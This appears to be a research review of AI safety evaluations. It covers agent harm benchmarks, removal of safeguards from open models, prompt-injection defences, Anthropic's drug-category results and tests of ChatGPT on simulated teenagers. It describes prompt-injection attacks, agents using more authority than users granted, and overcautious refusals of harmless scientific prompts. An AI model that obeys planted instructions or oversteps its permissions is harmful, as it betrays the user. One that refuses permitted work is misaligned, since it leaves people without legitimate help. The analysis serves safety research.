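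The table shows how often the agent complied with harmful requests in AgentHarm tasks that the researchers kept out of training. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Category | Before | After | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraud | 75.0% | 14.1% | 60.9 points | 81% |
| Cybercrime | 78.1% | 15.6% | 62.5 points | 80% |
| Harassment | 68.8% | 10.9% | 57.9 points | 84% |
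| Physical harm | 73.4% | 12.5% | 60.9 points | 83% |
| Illicit behavior | 64.2% | 9.4% | 54.8 points | 85% |

Illicit behavior shows the smallest improvement in points and the largest in relative terms, while cybercrime shows the reverse. Someone could therefore argue that training neglected either one by choosing which measure to report. There is no separate row for drugs, but any drug tasks in the test probably fall under illicit behavior.

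The "before" model was a released assistant model, so the table shows what FATE added to whatever safety training the developer had already done. Yin and colleagues don't name the model in this table, but its averages match their results for Qwen3-8B. Across five models from different developers, overall compliance ranged from 62.5% to 71.9% before FATE and from 12.5% to 17.2% after.

The researchers also checked whether any additional training would have had the same effect. Training Qwen3-8B for longer without FATE reduced harmful compliance only from 71.9% to 67.2%, and training it directly on its failed attempts raised compliance to 75.0%. With FATE, success on legitimate tasks rose from 74.2% to 83.6%. The two controls make it likely that FATE itself caused the improvement, but the training and test tasks came from the same benchmarks, so the improvement might be smaller on other kinds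 of tasks.

The category figures are less reliable than the overall ones. Yin and colleagues don't give the number of test tasks, but every harmful compliance rate in their comparison of six Qwen3 sizes is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests about 32 harmful tasks. With 32 tasks, the 95% intervals for Qwen3-8B's rate would be about 55% to 84% before training and 5% to 28% after, so the overall fall would still be clear. But each of the five categories would have only six or seven tasks, and a single task would move a category's score by about 15 points. Some of the published category rates are also hard to reconcile with so few tasks, even averaged over three runs. AgentHarm has 11 harm categories, and the researchers don't explain how they arrived at five. The table supports a fall in compliance across different kinds of harm, but it can't show which kinds fell most or least.

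### Removing safeguards from released models

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization FAR.AI, compared released open models with copies whose safeguards had been removed. The tests covered Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, or weights, and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. FAR.AI has also proposed that developers report results from before and after mitigation.

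Their main measure combines willingness and knowledge. They estimated willingness from the share of dangerous requests that a model complied with, using 283 requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. For knowledge they used accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test of related but harmless facts. They multiplied the two:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

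The safety gap is the difference in this product between the copy without safeguards and the original. In the biology tests, most original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the modified copies complied with up to 95%. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception because it complied much more often even before the researchers modified it.

Accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The developer's safety training had therefore taught the models to withhold information without erasing it.

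This also explains most of why the safety gap grows with model size. If accuracy stays the same, the gap equals accuracy multiplied by the change in compliance. Suppose compliance rises from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model. The gap is then about 0.50 (0.55 × 0.90) for the smallest and about 0.77 (0.85 × 0.90) for the largest. The larger model has a wider gap because it is more accurate, even though safety training changed compliance by the same amount in both. A growing safety gap therefore doesn't mean that safety training works better on larger models.

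A modified copy only approximates the model before safety training. One removal method reduced the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, so it changed more than refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product can also overstate the danger if a model that knows the harmless facts is worse at answering the dangerous request. They studied only two model families, and neither had safeguards designed to resist removal.

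The size of the difference also depends on which requests are tested. Messenger cites a survey by Sokhansanj in which modified models complied with 74% to 80% of unsafe requests and the originals with 19%. That effect is also large, but the originals appear several times more compliant than most of FAR.AI's. Weapons requests are among the clearest cases for refusal, so FAR.AI's figures are a poor guide to how the same models would handle drug questions.

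### Whether safety training can make an agent less safe

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that safety training can increase harmful behavior in agents, although all these results suggest that it reduces such behavior. When a model writes instructions for a crime, they argue, the harm is in the text, so refusing to write it prevents the harm. But when an agent deletes a record, the command may look the same whether or not the user authorized the deletion. The deletion is harmful if the agent used more authority than the user granted, and the model may have no information about what the user granted.

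Li and Zhao set three conditions for a safe action: it accomplishes what the user intended, stays within the authority the user granted, and does not follow instructions planted by someone else. A refusal rate doesn't show whether an agent has broken the second condition. An agent that opens the whole account when it needs only one folder has still completed the task without refusing anything, so an ordinary test would record a success. They conclude that a mechanism outside the model should check each action against the user's permissions.

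Their evidence that training can backfire comes mainly from an earlier experiment on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested small models before and after training meant to make them ignore such instructions, using methods including StruQ and SecAlign. The agents attempted 97 ordinary tasks, and the researchers separately gave the models 289 attacks and 61 legitimate technical texts that contained security terms.

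| Model and training | Tasks completed | Attacks refused | Legitimate texts refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B, no added training | 86.6% | 82.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with StruQ | 80.4% | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B with SecAlign | 63.9% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B, no added training | 50.5% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B with StruQ | 14.4% | 18.0% | 54.5% |
| Mistral-7B with SecAlign | 1.0% | 6.6% | 36.1% |

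In three of the four cases, the trained model completed fewer tasks and also refused fewer attacks. Li and Zhao attribute this to shortcuts. The models had learned to react to words and formats common in the training attacks, so they rejected harmless text that looked similar and missed attacks that looked different. Safety training can therefore make a model both less useful and less safe, at least when the training is this narrow and the model is this small.

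Some of the other evidence is weaker than the headline result. Li and Zhao emphasize that trained models failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of tasks, and argue that such failures ruin the whole task. But Llama-3-8B with StruQ failed the first step on 75 of the 97 tasks and still completed 78, so it must have completed at least 56 tasks after failing the first step. A newer method, Meta SecAlign, completed 83 tasks, one fewer than the untrained Llama-3-8B, but it was built on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. It still refused fewer attacks than Llama-3.1-8B did, 68.0% compared with 79.6%.

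The objection's main weakness is that it generalizes from a few defenses against planted instructions to all safety training. Zhang and colleagues taught agents to refuse harmful requests, and the agents' scores on legitimate tasks fell by at most 5.8 points. FATE is a more direct counterexample, because Yin and colleagues also tested it on planted instructions, using the same family of agent tasks as Li and Zhao. For Qwen3-8B, FATE cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 81.2% to 54.0% and raised the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack from 13.2% to 39.2%. One difference is that FATE trained on whole attempts at a task and rejected corrections that were safe only because the model gave up on the task.

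Results from a much larger model also suggest that training can make agents resist such attacks. In Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a computer, with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, single attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview. The comparison doesn't show which part of training was responsible, but the resistance didn't come from an external filter.

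More than half the attacks still succeeded against Qwen3-8B after FATE, which is a good reason to limit an agent's permissions, as Li and Zhao recommend. Their objection is weaker for written answers, where they accept that refusal training works. But drug questions don't fit their distinction neatly, because the harm in a written answer often depends on who is asking.

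## How to read results by category: illegal drugs in Claude models in 2026

Anthropic commented on how its models handle illegal drugs in six system cards between April and September 2026. Only the first gives anything close to a failure rate for the category. In the others, Anthropic reports a change from an earlier model, attributes part of a lower overall score to drugs, or describes the answers without a number. Readers have to work out the size of the problem from the overall scores, which they can do only within limits.

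### The results in date order

The drug category first appeared in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7. Anthropic found that the model failed to respond appropriately to requests about illegal and controlled substances more than 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The overall harmless response rates were much closer, at 97.84% for Mythos Preview and 99.27% for Opus 4.6.

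Drugs almost certainly explain most of that difference, because the two models scored 99.14% and 99.19% on Anthropic's harder set, which had no drug requests.

Few people could have encountered the weakness at first, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners and restricted them to cybersecurity work. But Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.7 generally available on April 16, according to allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Anthropic later described illegal substances as that model's weakest area on single harmful requests.

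Opus 4.8 followed on May 28. Its harmless response rate on drug requests was about 10 points higher than Opus 4.7's on the API, and the improvement on claude.ai was larger. It more reliably declined to give harmful information about synthesis and high-risk dosing, but still tended to give specific usage guidance when the user seemed likely to go ahead anyway.

On June 9, Anthropic reported, without publishing a rate, that Claude Mythos 5 continued to give such guidance. Later that month, Claude Sonnet 5's overall score on the API was about one point lower than Sonnet 4.6's. Anthropic attributed the drop primarily to drug exchanges in which the model's advice sometimes included specific doses. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored lower still, and Anthropic named illegal substances and disordered eating as the two main causes.

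The lowest overall score came on September 1, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. They scored 1.67 points below Opus 5 on the API, and Anthropic traced most of that gap to illegal substances and less of it to disordered eating and targeted violence. The model often refused the explicit request and then gave related practical detail. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but described specific ways to make injecting safer.

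| Date of card | Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Drug result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | 97.84% | – | Over 25% failed |
| May 28 | Opus 4.7 (retested) | 97.43% | 97.78% | Weakest category |
| May 28 | Opus 4.8 | 97.98% | 99.17% | About 10 points better than Opus 4.7 |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | Usage guidance continued (observed in Mythos 5) |
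| June 30 | Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | Main cause of a lower API score |
| July 24 | Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | A main cause, with disordered eating |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | Most of the gap to Opus 5 on the API |

The public summaries are less helpful for newer models. Anthropic's Transparency Hub page dated October 2 (Anthropic, 2026) gives selected test results, but its summaries of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 contain no drug result. Its summary of Claude Opus 5.5 features disordered eating instead, with a harmless response rate of 95.64% on the API, down from 96.89% for Opus 5. In the five earlier comparisons between models, the disordered eating score moved in the same direction as the drug score, though sometimes by less than the margin of error. The drop is therefore a slight reason to doubt that Opus 5.5 improved on drugs, but it can't replace a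 drug score.

The summaries leave out many tests, so a missing result doesn't mean Anthropic stopped measuring the category. Anyone extending the series should check the single-turn results in the full cards for these models and for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November.

### How one category moves an average

If a category makes up a share *w* of the test, and its failure rate changes by Δ*f* while all the others stay the same, the overall failure rate changes by

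Δ*F* = *w* × Δ*f*

Anthropic doesn't publish each category's share. The April changes to the list raised the number of categories from 15 in February to 16, the same number Anthropic reported in May. The simplest assumption is that all categories count equally, which would give each a share of 1/16, or 6.25%.

Suppose Opus 4.6 failed on 4% of drug requests and Mythos Preview on 26%, which fits the published limits. Under the assumption above, this 22-point difference would make Mythos Preview's overall harmless response rate lower by 22/16, or about 1.4 points, and the reported difference was 1.43. Opus 4.8's improvement of about 10 points on drug requests should raise its overall rate by about 0.6 points, and the reported rise was 0.55.

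These matches don't prove that the shares are equal, but the April figures rule out a much larger share for drugs. The two models' drug failure rates differed by more than 20 points, and the drug category produced nearly all of a 1.43-point overall difference, so the drug share can't be much more than 1.43/20, or about 7%. It could be smaller; if drugs made up only 4% of the test, the same overall difference would require a gap of about 36 points on drug requests. All the estimates below assume equal shares and would change in the same way if the drug share were smaller.

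A category with a small share of the requests can still produce most of the failures. Its share of all failures is

*w* × *f* / *F*

where *f* is the category's failure rate and *F* is the overall rate. Mythos Preview's overall failure rate was 2.16%. A drug failure rate of 25% would account for 0.0625 × 25 / 2.16, or about 72% of all its failures, and the true rate was higher than 25%. For Opus 4.6, whose overall failure rate was 0.73%, the drug category could account for at most about 43%.

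The same calculation limits how badly Mythos Preview can have done in other categories. Its failure rates across the 16 categories must add up to about 34.6 percentage points (16 × 2.16). Drugs account for more than 25 of those points, which leaves less than 10 for the other fifteen categories combined. None of those can therefore have had a failure rate above 10%, so drugs must have been the weakest category. With the 26% and 4% assumed earlier, the average failure rate in the other fifteen categories would be 0.57% for Mythos Preview and 0.51% for Opus 4.6, which would make the two models almost equally safe on this test apart from drugs.

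An average can also stay level while one category gets much worse. If one category's failure rate rose by 10 points and the other fifteen each fell by 0.67 points, the average would not change.

The mix of categories in a test also doesn't reflect what any particular service's users ask. Suppose that 30% of the harmful requests sent to a nightlife information service concern drugs, and that the models fail at the rates assumed above. Mythos Preview would then fail on about 8.2% of the harmful requests, compared with 2.16% on Anthropic's test, and Opus 4.6 would fail on about 1.6%, compared with 0.73%. For choosing a model for such a service, an average weighted by the requests it expects is better than the developer's average, but calculating it requires the failure rate for each category.

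### Estimating the missing drug rates

If a single category caused the whole change in the overall failure rate, its own failure rate would have to change by 16 times as much. The table gives that larger change for the five comparisons where Anthropic says how drugs contributed. A plus sign means more failures.

| Comparison on the API | Change in overall failure rate | Equivalent change in one category | Anthropic's account of drugs |
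|---|---:|---:|---|
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | +1.43 points | +22.9 points | Over 20 points worse |
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 | −0.55 points | −8.8 points | About 10 points better |
| Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 | +1.06 points | +17.0 points | Primary cause |
| Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 | +1.12 points | +17.9 points | Primary cause, with disordered eating |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 | +1.67 points | +26.7 points | Majority of the gap |

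The first two rows can be used to check the method, because Anthropic gives separate drug figures for them and the method's results are close to those figures. For the other three rows, we can infer a rough lower limit from Anthropic's wording. If "primarily" means more than half, Sonnet 5's drug failure rate was at least 8.5 points higher than Sonnet 4.6's, and perhaps as much as 17 points higher.

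For Opus 5, the estimate needs one more step because Anthropic attributes the lower overall score to two categories, drugs and disordered eating. It reports disordered eating separately, with rates of 96.89% for Opus 5 and 97.70% for Opus 4.8. That 0.81-point difference would lower the overall score by only 0.05 points. Opus 5's overall score was 1.12 points lower, so nearly all of the two categories' effect must have come from drugs. Opus 5's drug failure rate would then be at least 8 points higher than Opus 4.8's. Someone who read only Anthropic's sentence might reasonably think the two categories contributed about equally.

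Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 amounts to at least another 13 points. Adding the two steps, Fable 5.1's failure rate on drug requests was at least 21 points higher than that of Opus 4.8, released three months earlier. The improvement Anthropic reported in May had not carried over to the newer models, at least on the API.

The size of that decline is much less certain than its direction. Fable 5.1's overall score has a margin of error of ±0.73 points, equivalent to about ±12 points in a single category. The calculation also assumes equal shares and converts words such as "primarily" into fractions. The 21-point figure is therefore a rough estimate rather than a measured result.

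Knowing how much a failure rate changed, and why, doesn't tell readers how high it is. Opus 4.7's overall failure rate of 2.57% means that its category rates added up to about 41 points. Its published rates for child safety, self-harm and disordered eating account for fewer than 4 of those points, so it can have failed on at most about 37% of drug requests. A 10-point improvement in Opus 4.8 could have lowered the rate from 37% to 27%, or from 12% to 2%. A rate of 2% is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's remark that Opus 4.8 still tended to give usage guidance, but nothing published in May shows whether the rate was 27% or, say, 15%. A rate of 27% would still be a serious weakness by Anthropic's own standard, and roughly twice as bad as 15%.

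The drug failure rate can be estimated more precisely when the overall failure rate is low. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 failed on 0.47% of harmful requests, so its drug failure rate would be at most 7.5% (16 × 0.47%) even if every failure concerned drugs. The limit is 12.8% for Sonnet 5 and about 23% for Opus 5, so Opus 5's claude.ai score does not rule out a substantial drug problem. Anthropic says the system prompt only partly mitigates the pattern in that model.

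### When scores from different cards are comparable

Anthropic has published three overall scores for Mythos Preview: 97.84% in April, 97.23% in May and 95.86% in June. Part of the June drop comes from a change in reporting. The June score covers only the mode in which the model reasons before answering, while the earlier scores average results with and without reasoning. But the April score for the reasoning mode alone was 97.35%, so it still fell 1.49 points in two months. That is slightly more than the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 that first drew attention to drugs.

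Anthropic changed the test by introducing a stricter grader in May and, in June, rewriting the requests about violence to focus on planning and logistics. Between the May and June cards, Opus 4.8's score fell from 97.98% to 97.46% and Sonnet 4.6's from 98.18% to 97.71%. Both models already existed and their scores fell by similar amounts, which suggests that the changes to the test caused the drop. If the new violence requests caused all of it, each model's failure rate in that category rose by about 8 percentage points.

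The overall score can therefore mislead anyone using it to track drug results. Opus 4.8 scored 0.55 points higher than Opus 4.7, mostly because it gave better answers about drugs. Twelve days later, its score fell by 0.52 points, probably for reasons unrelated to drugs. A chart of the published scores would show almost no net progress from Opus 4.7 in May to Opus 4.8 in June.

The API scores from June to September are easier to compare. Fable 5 scores 96.94% and Mythos 5 scores 97.09% in all four cards from that period, and Sonnet 5's score changes only from 96.65% to 96.67%. Anthropic may have reprinted earlier results instead of rerunning the older models, but it would have had little reason to do so if it had substantially changed the requests or the grading. The decline from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 is therefore probably due more to differences between the models than to changes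 in the test.

Fable 5.1's API score covers only the reasoning mode, while the scores of the Opus and Sonnet models average both modes. In April, Mythos Preview's score differed between modes, but Opus 4.6 scored 99.27% in both. Comparing Opus 5's score in the reasoning mode alone with Fable 5.1's would show whether the mix of modes accounts for some of Opus 5's lead.

The claude.ai scores are less stable. Fable 5 scored 98.51% there in June and July and 99.54% in September, while the model and its API score stayed the same. Anthropic probably revised the system prompt or the other protections it included in the claude.ai test. A claude.ai score therefore describes the product on the date of the test, and Anthropic calls its June results a snapshot.

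Even a comparison within one card can depend on details that the average leaves out. The April card breaks down the overall scores by language:

| Language | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 97.64% | 98.37% | 0.73 points |
| Russian | 97.97% | 99.20% | 1.23 points |
| French | 97.78% | 99.16% | 1.38 points |
| Korean | 98.01% | 99.51% | 1.50 points |
| Hindi | 98.06% | 99.59% | 1.53 points |
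| Arabic | 97.90% | 99.71% | 1.81 points |
| Chinese | 97.53% | 99.36% | 1.83 points |

The difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 in English was half the average. Mythos Preview did about equally well in every language, whereas Opus 4.6 did noticeably worse in English than in the others. If drugs explain the difference in each language, Mythos Preview's drug failure rate was about 12 points higher than Opus 4.6's in English and about 29 points higher in Arabic and Chinese. Anthropic gives no error margins for these figures, so the exact order of the languages means little. But someone who tested only in English might have reported a much smaller gap between the two models.

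Finally, two models with the same drug failure rate may fail in ways that aren't equally dangerous. A model that fails on 20% of requests by giving too much detail about safer use is less dangerous than one that fails on 20% by explaining how to make a drug. Opus 4.8 improved on synthesis and high-risk dosing, and the failures Anthropic describes afterward are mostly about using drugs. Anthropic doesn't break the failures down by subtopic or report their severity, so readers can't tell from the rising failure rate how much the danger to users rose.

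### Whether the gap was new in April

A poor result in a newly tested category may reflect long-standing behavior, even though it can look like a sudden decline. Opus 4.6's overall score fell from 99.64% in February to 99.27% in April, although the model was the same. If all categories count equally, their failure rates added up to about 5.4 percentage points in February (15 × 0.36) and 11.7 in April (16 × 0.73). The new disordered eating category accounts for about 1.5 of the additional 6.3 points. That leaves slightly under 5 for drugs, which agrees with Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.6 failed less than 5% of the time in that category. The model was probably already giving these answers before Anthropic began counting them.

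Anthropic ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on the same requests, so the much larger gap in Mythos Preview was new compared with Opus 4.6. It may not have been new for Claude models in general. Sonnet 4.6, also released before Anthropic added the drug category, scored 98.53% on the standard requests in April, 0.74 percentage points below Opus 4.6. On the set without drug requests, it scored 99.27%, slightly above Opus 4.6. This suggests that Sonnet 4.6 also did worse on drug requests. If drugs explain the whole 0.74-point difference, its failure rate on drug requests was about 12 points higher than Opus 4.6's, or between 12% and 17%.

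This estimate is indirect, because the set without drug requests was in English only and covered fewer policy areas. If it is roughly right, Opus 4.6 was unusually good on drug requests, so comparing Mythos Preview with it exaggerated how much Mythos Preview's result differed from those of earlier models. It would also mean that Sonnet 5's lower score in June was a further decline from a model that already had the problem.

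Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so the April results don't show how older models would perform. A developer that adds a category can check this cheaply by running several older models on the new requests and publishing each model's rate for the category. If all the models fail about as often, the weakness is old, but if only the newest does, something in its training probably changed.

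## How to check the finding against other models and tests

The Claude results come from one developer's models and the same developer's test. They can't show whether drug questions are hard for language models in general, whether Claude is unusually weak on them, or whether Anthropic's test is unusually strict. To find out, a tester would send the same requests to several developers' models and use the same grader for all of them. The number to compare is each model's residual gap, the amount by which its failure rate on drugs exceeds its failure rate in other categories:

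residual gap = *f*(drugs) − *f*(other categories)

If Claude's gap is 20 points and three competing models have gaps of 17, 19 and 22, then either models in general handle drug requests badly or the test is harsher on drugs than on other subjects. A second set of drug requests, written by other people and graded under a different policy, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the competitors' gaps are close to zero, Claude's training is the more likely cause.

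If a test uses 100 separate requests in each group, and the model fails on 25% of the drug requests and 5% of the others, the margin of error on the gap is about ±9.5 points. A test of that size can confirm a 20-point gap but not a 5-point one. Independent tests have so far covered only parts of this comparison, and the best of them are of OpenAI's models.

### Simulated teenagers asking ChatGPT about drugs

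The best-known test with a separate drug score is *Fake Friend* (2025), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. The group's researchers registered three ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds. One persona was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one, a boy, wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 questions for each persona and asked them in recorded conversations of up to two hours. Within two minutes, ChatGPT gave the boy a personal plan for getting drunk, and within twelve it gave him advice on combining substances.

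The percentages come from a separate experiment. The researchers sent each of the 60 questions to the API 20 times, using the version of GPT-4o closest to the one in ChatGPT, and read all 1,200 answers themselves. They labeled an answer harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behavior. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. The researchers judged 53% of all the answers harmful, including half of the answers about drugs and alcohol.

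These requests were sent through the API, not from the teenagers' accounts. Some of the drug questions hinted at a young user by mentioning school or parents, but most could equally have come from an adult. Several were about alcohol or asked for general facts, such as whether steroids make people taller. Some of these might count as legitimate requests in Anthropic's test, so the 50% can't be compared directly with a Claude failure rate. Still, GPT-4o often gave risky practical information about drugs to a user of unknown age.

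ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 questions in the recorded conversations, while 36 questions drew at least one harmful answer through the API. For Claude, the product was usually safer than the API. The two comparisons differ, though, because the ChatGPT conversations built up context over many messages and the researchers kept asking after refusals.

The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the ChatGPT conversations for *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity and then gave detailed, personalized plans anyway. Anthropic later described a similar mixture in Claude's answers about drugs. OpenAI did not directly address the findings, but told the AP that it was still refining how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations and working on better ways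 to detect distress.

### Repeats of the test on newer models

The campaign group repeated the test after OpenAI released GPT-5. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the group sent the same 120 prompts to each model and judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, against 52 of GPT-4o's. The difference is about 9 percentage points, and its margin of error would be about ±13 points if the two sets of answers were independent. Using the same prompts may narrow that margin, but the result is weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse. The totals also combine drugs with self-harm and eating disorders.

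According to Futurism, OpenAI replied that it had made improvements in early October 2025, after the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 3 update that reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80% in conversations about mental and emotional distress. That figure does not cover drug questions. Better handling of distress might help some people who ask about drugs, but it would do little for a cheerful teenager planning a party.

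Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) carried out the most useful repeat in *Beyond Simulations*. They sent 30 of the campaign group's prompts, ten on each theme, to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 through the API without a system prompt. They also tested Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, without its additional safety classifiers. They planned to collect 100 answers to each prompt and used GPT-4o to grade them. The table compares their results with the original ones. The last column is the drug rate minus the average rate for the other two themes.

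| Model | Drugs and alcohol | Eating disorders | Suicide and self-harm | Residual gap for drugs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o (original test) | 49.5% | 66.0% | 44.0% | −5.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 31.0% | 18.0% | 12.0% | +16.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 58.0% | 44.0% | +3.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.0% | 54.0% | 29.0% | +3.5 points |
| Ash | 9.9% | 8.4% | 0.4% | +5.5 points |

Drugs were the worst theme for GPT-5 and, narrowly, for Ash. They were the second worst, after eating disorders, for the other three models. When the researchers sent a follow-up message and graded the second answer, drugs kept the same rank for all three newer GPT models. Eating disorders and self-harm are also difficult subjects, so a small gap between them and drugs doesn't show that a model handles drugs as well as fraud or violent extremism.

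The exact rates are less trustworthy than the finding that harmful drug answers were common. Stamatis and three of the other five authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so they had a commercial interest in Ash's rivals doing poorly. But they had less reason to favor one theme over another within the same GPT model.

Some of the numbers also look odd. In all three themes and both rounds, every count of harmful answers for the GPT models is a multiple of ten, which is extremely unlikely with about 1,000 separate answers per theme. The researchers may have collected 100 answers per theme and counted each ten times. The published chi-square statistics, which measure how strongly two rates differ, match the listed rates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 but not for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 statistics would fit failure rates of about 73% on drugs and 72% on eating disorders. Drugs are a weak category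 under either set of figures, but the ranking for GPT-5.2 is uncertain.

The choice of prompts also matters a great deal when there are only ten or twenty per theme. If repeated answers to one prompt were always the same, the original test would amount to 20 answers per theme, and the margin of error on its 16-point difference between drugs and eating disorders would be about ±30 points. The answers did vary, so the true margin is smaller, but it is much wider than it would be if all 400 answers per theme were independent.

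A model's safety score can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In the same experiment, Stamatis and colleagues also gave the GPT models clearly unsafe requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders from SimpleSafetyTests, an older benchmark. All 2,000 of GPT-5.1's answers were safe, but it gave harmful answers to the campaign group's subtler questions about eating disorders 58% of the time. A developer that tests only blatant drug requests could likewise report a nearly perfect score for a model that fails on half of the ordinary-sounding ones.

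### A test made mostly of drug questions

In *Forbidden Science*, Noever and McKee (2025) compared how often models from four developers declined to answer questions about drugs and chemicals. They wrote 512 prompts, using substance names from public US government databases. Of these prompts, 86% concerned controlled substances, including pharmaceuticals, which are drugs whose production, sale or possession the law restricts. Another 9% concerned chemicals useful for recycling plastic, and 5% concerned hazardous industrial substances.

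The published refusal rates cover all 512 prompts, but readers can use them to calculate the lowest and highest possible rates for the drug prompts alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of all prompts, so it refused between 69% of the drug prompts (59/86), if it refused every non-drug prompt, and 85% (73/86), if it refused none of them. The last column gives the same limits for the other models.

| Model | Refused, all prompts | Possible range for drug prompts |
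|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 69% to 85% |
| Grok-2 | 20% | 7% to 23% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 0% to 12% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |

Claude was therefore by far the most restrictive of the four on drugs, regardless of the results on the other prompts. The order of Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo is less certain because their ranges overlap. All four models are old (GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023 and the Grok-2 version from December 2024), so the results are weak evidence about current products. Still, they make it hard to argue that Claude models have always been permissive about drugs.

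The table doesn't reliably show which model is safer. One prompt asked how a form of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, could be modified for safer or more effective medical use. Claude refused, said that an answer could enable illegal production, and suggested proper research channels. GPT-3.5 Turbo made general suggestions that a pharmacology lecturer might also make, such as a slow-release form and a combination with naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. Counting refusals makes Claude look better on this prompt, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer offered some help to a student and little to a criminal.

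Refusing a scientific question prevents harm only if the person would have misused the answer, the answer would have worked, and the person couldn't easily have found it elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that a model refuses questions from 1,000 people, 1% of whom mean harm. If half of the answers would have been usable and one in five of the people who mean harm had no other source, the refusals prevent one harmful use (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2). They also turn away 990 people who meant no harm. For a question about making a new drug, the share of people who mean harm could be much higher, which would make a refusal easier to justify.

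Noever and McKee give some evidence on the last of the three conditions. For their three published examples, they searched the scientific literature and found more detailed information than the models had given. They also point out that language models sometimes invent details, which can make a dangerous answer useless. Neither point settles the matter, because a model can explain a technical paper to someone who couldn't understand it alone.

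A refusal can also give away the information. The researchers collected each model's written reasoning along with its answer, and warn that explaining why a question is dangerous may hint at what the person wanted to know. A grader who sees only the refusal would mark that response as safe.

*RefusalBench*, a biology test, includes harmless prompts as well as dangerous ones. It scores each model with Youden's *J*, which is

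*J* = refusal rate on dangerous prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, so a test of refusals alone would rate them about equally. On the harmless prompts, Grok 4.20 refused 3% and Kimi K2.6 refused 91%. Grok's *J* is therefore at least 92 points and Kimi's at most 9. *Forbidden Science* doesn't sort its prompts into dangerous and harmless ones, so nobody can calculate *J* from its results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 73% could reflect good judgment or a reaction to the names of drugs.

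### Broad comparisons between developers

Tests that cover more developers usually provide less information about drugs. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 24 models on violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, but not on drugs. AILuminate's published grades don't show separate results for drugs either, because the benchmark groups drug crimes with fraud and theft.

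*AIR-Bench 2024* was an early exception. It tested 22 models in 45 categories, including illegal and regulated substances. It singled out advice in regulated fields, automated decision-making and political persuasion as the weakest categories, but not drugs. Those models are now more than two years old. The requests were also written to match prohibitions in laws and company policies, so they may have included fewer of the everyday questions about drug use that Claude has trouble with.

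The benchmark has continued to add models. Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, published scores for eight models from the benchmark's October 2025 release, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is safer. The institute gives only four broad scores per model, and the score for legal and rights-related risks covers drugs together with privacy, discrimination and other crimes.

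| Model | Average | Legal and rights-related risks | Weakest broad area |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.95 | Content safety, 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | System and operational, 0.81 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 0.79 | 0.88 | System and operational, 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.74 | 0.83 | System and operational, 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.71 | 0.79 | System and operational, 0.55 |
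| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | 0.55 | 0.68 | System and operational, 0.29 |
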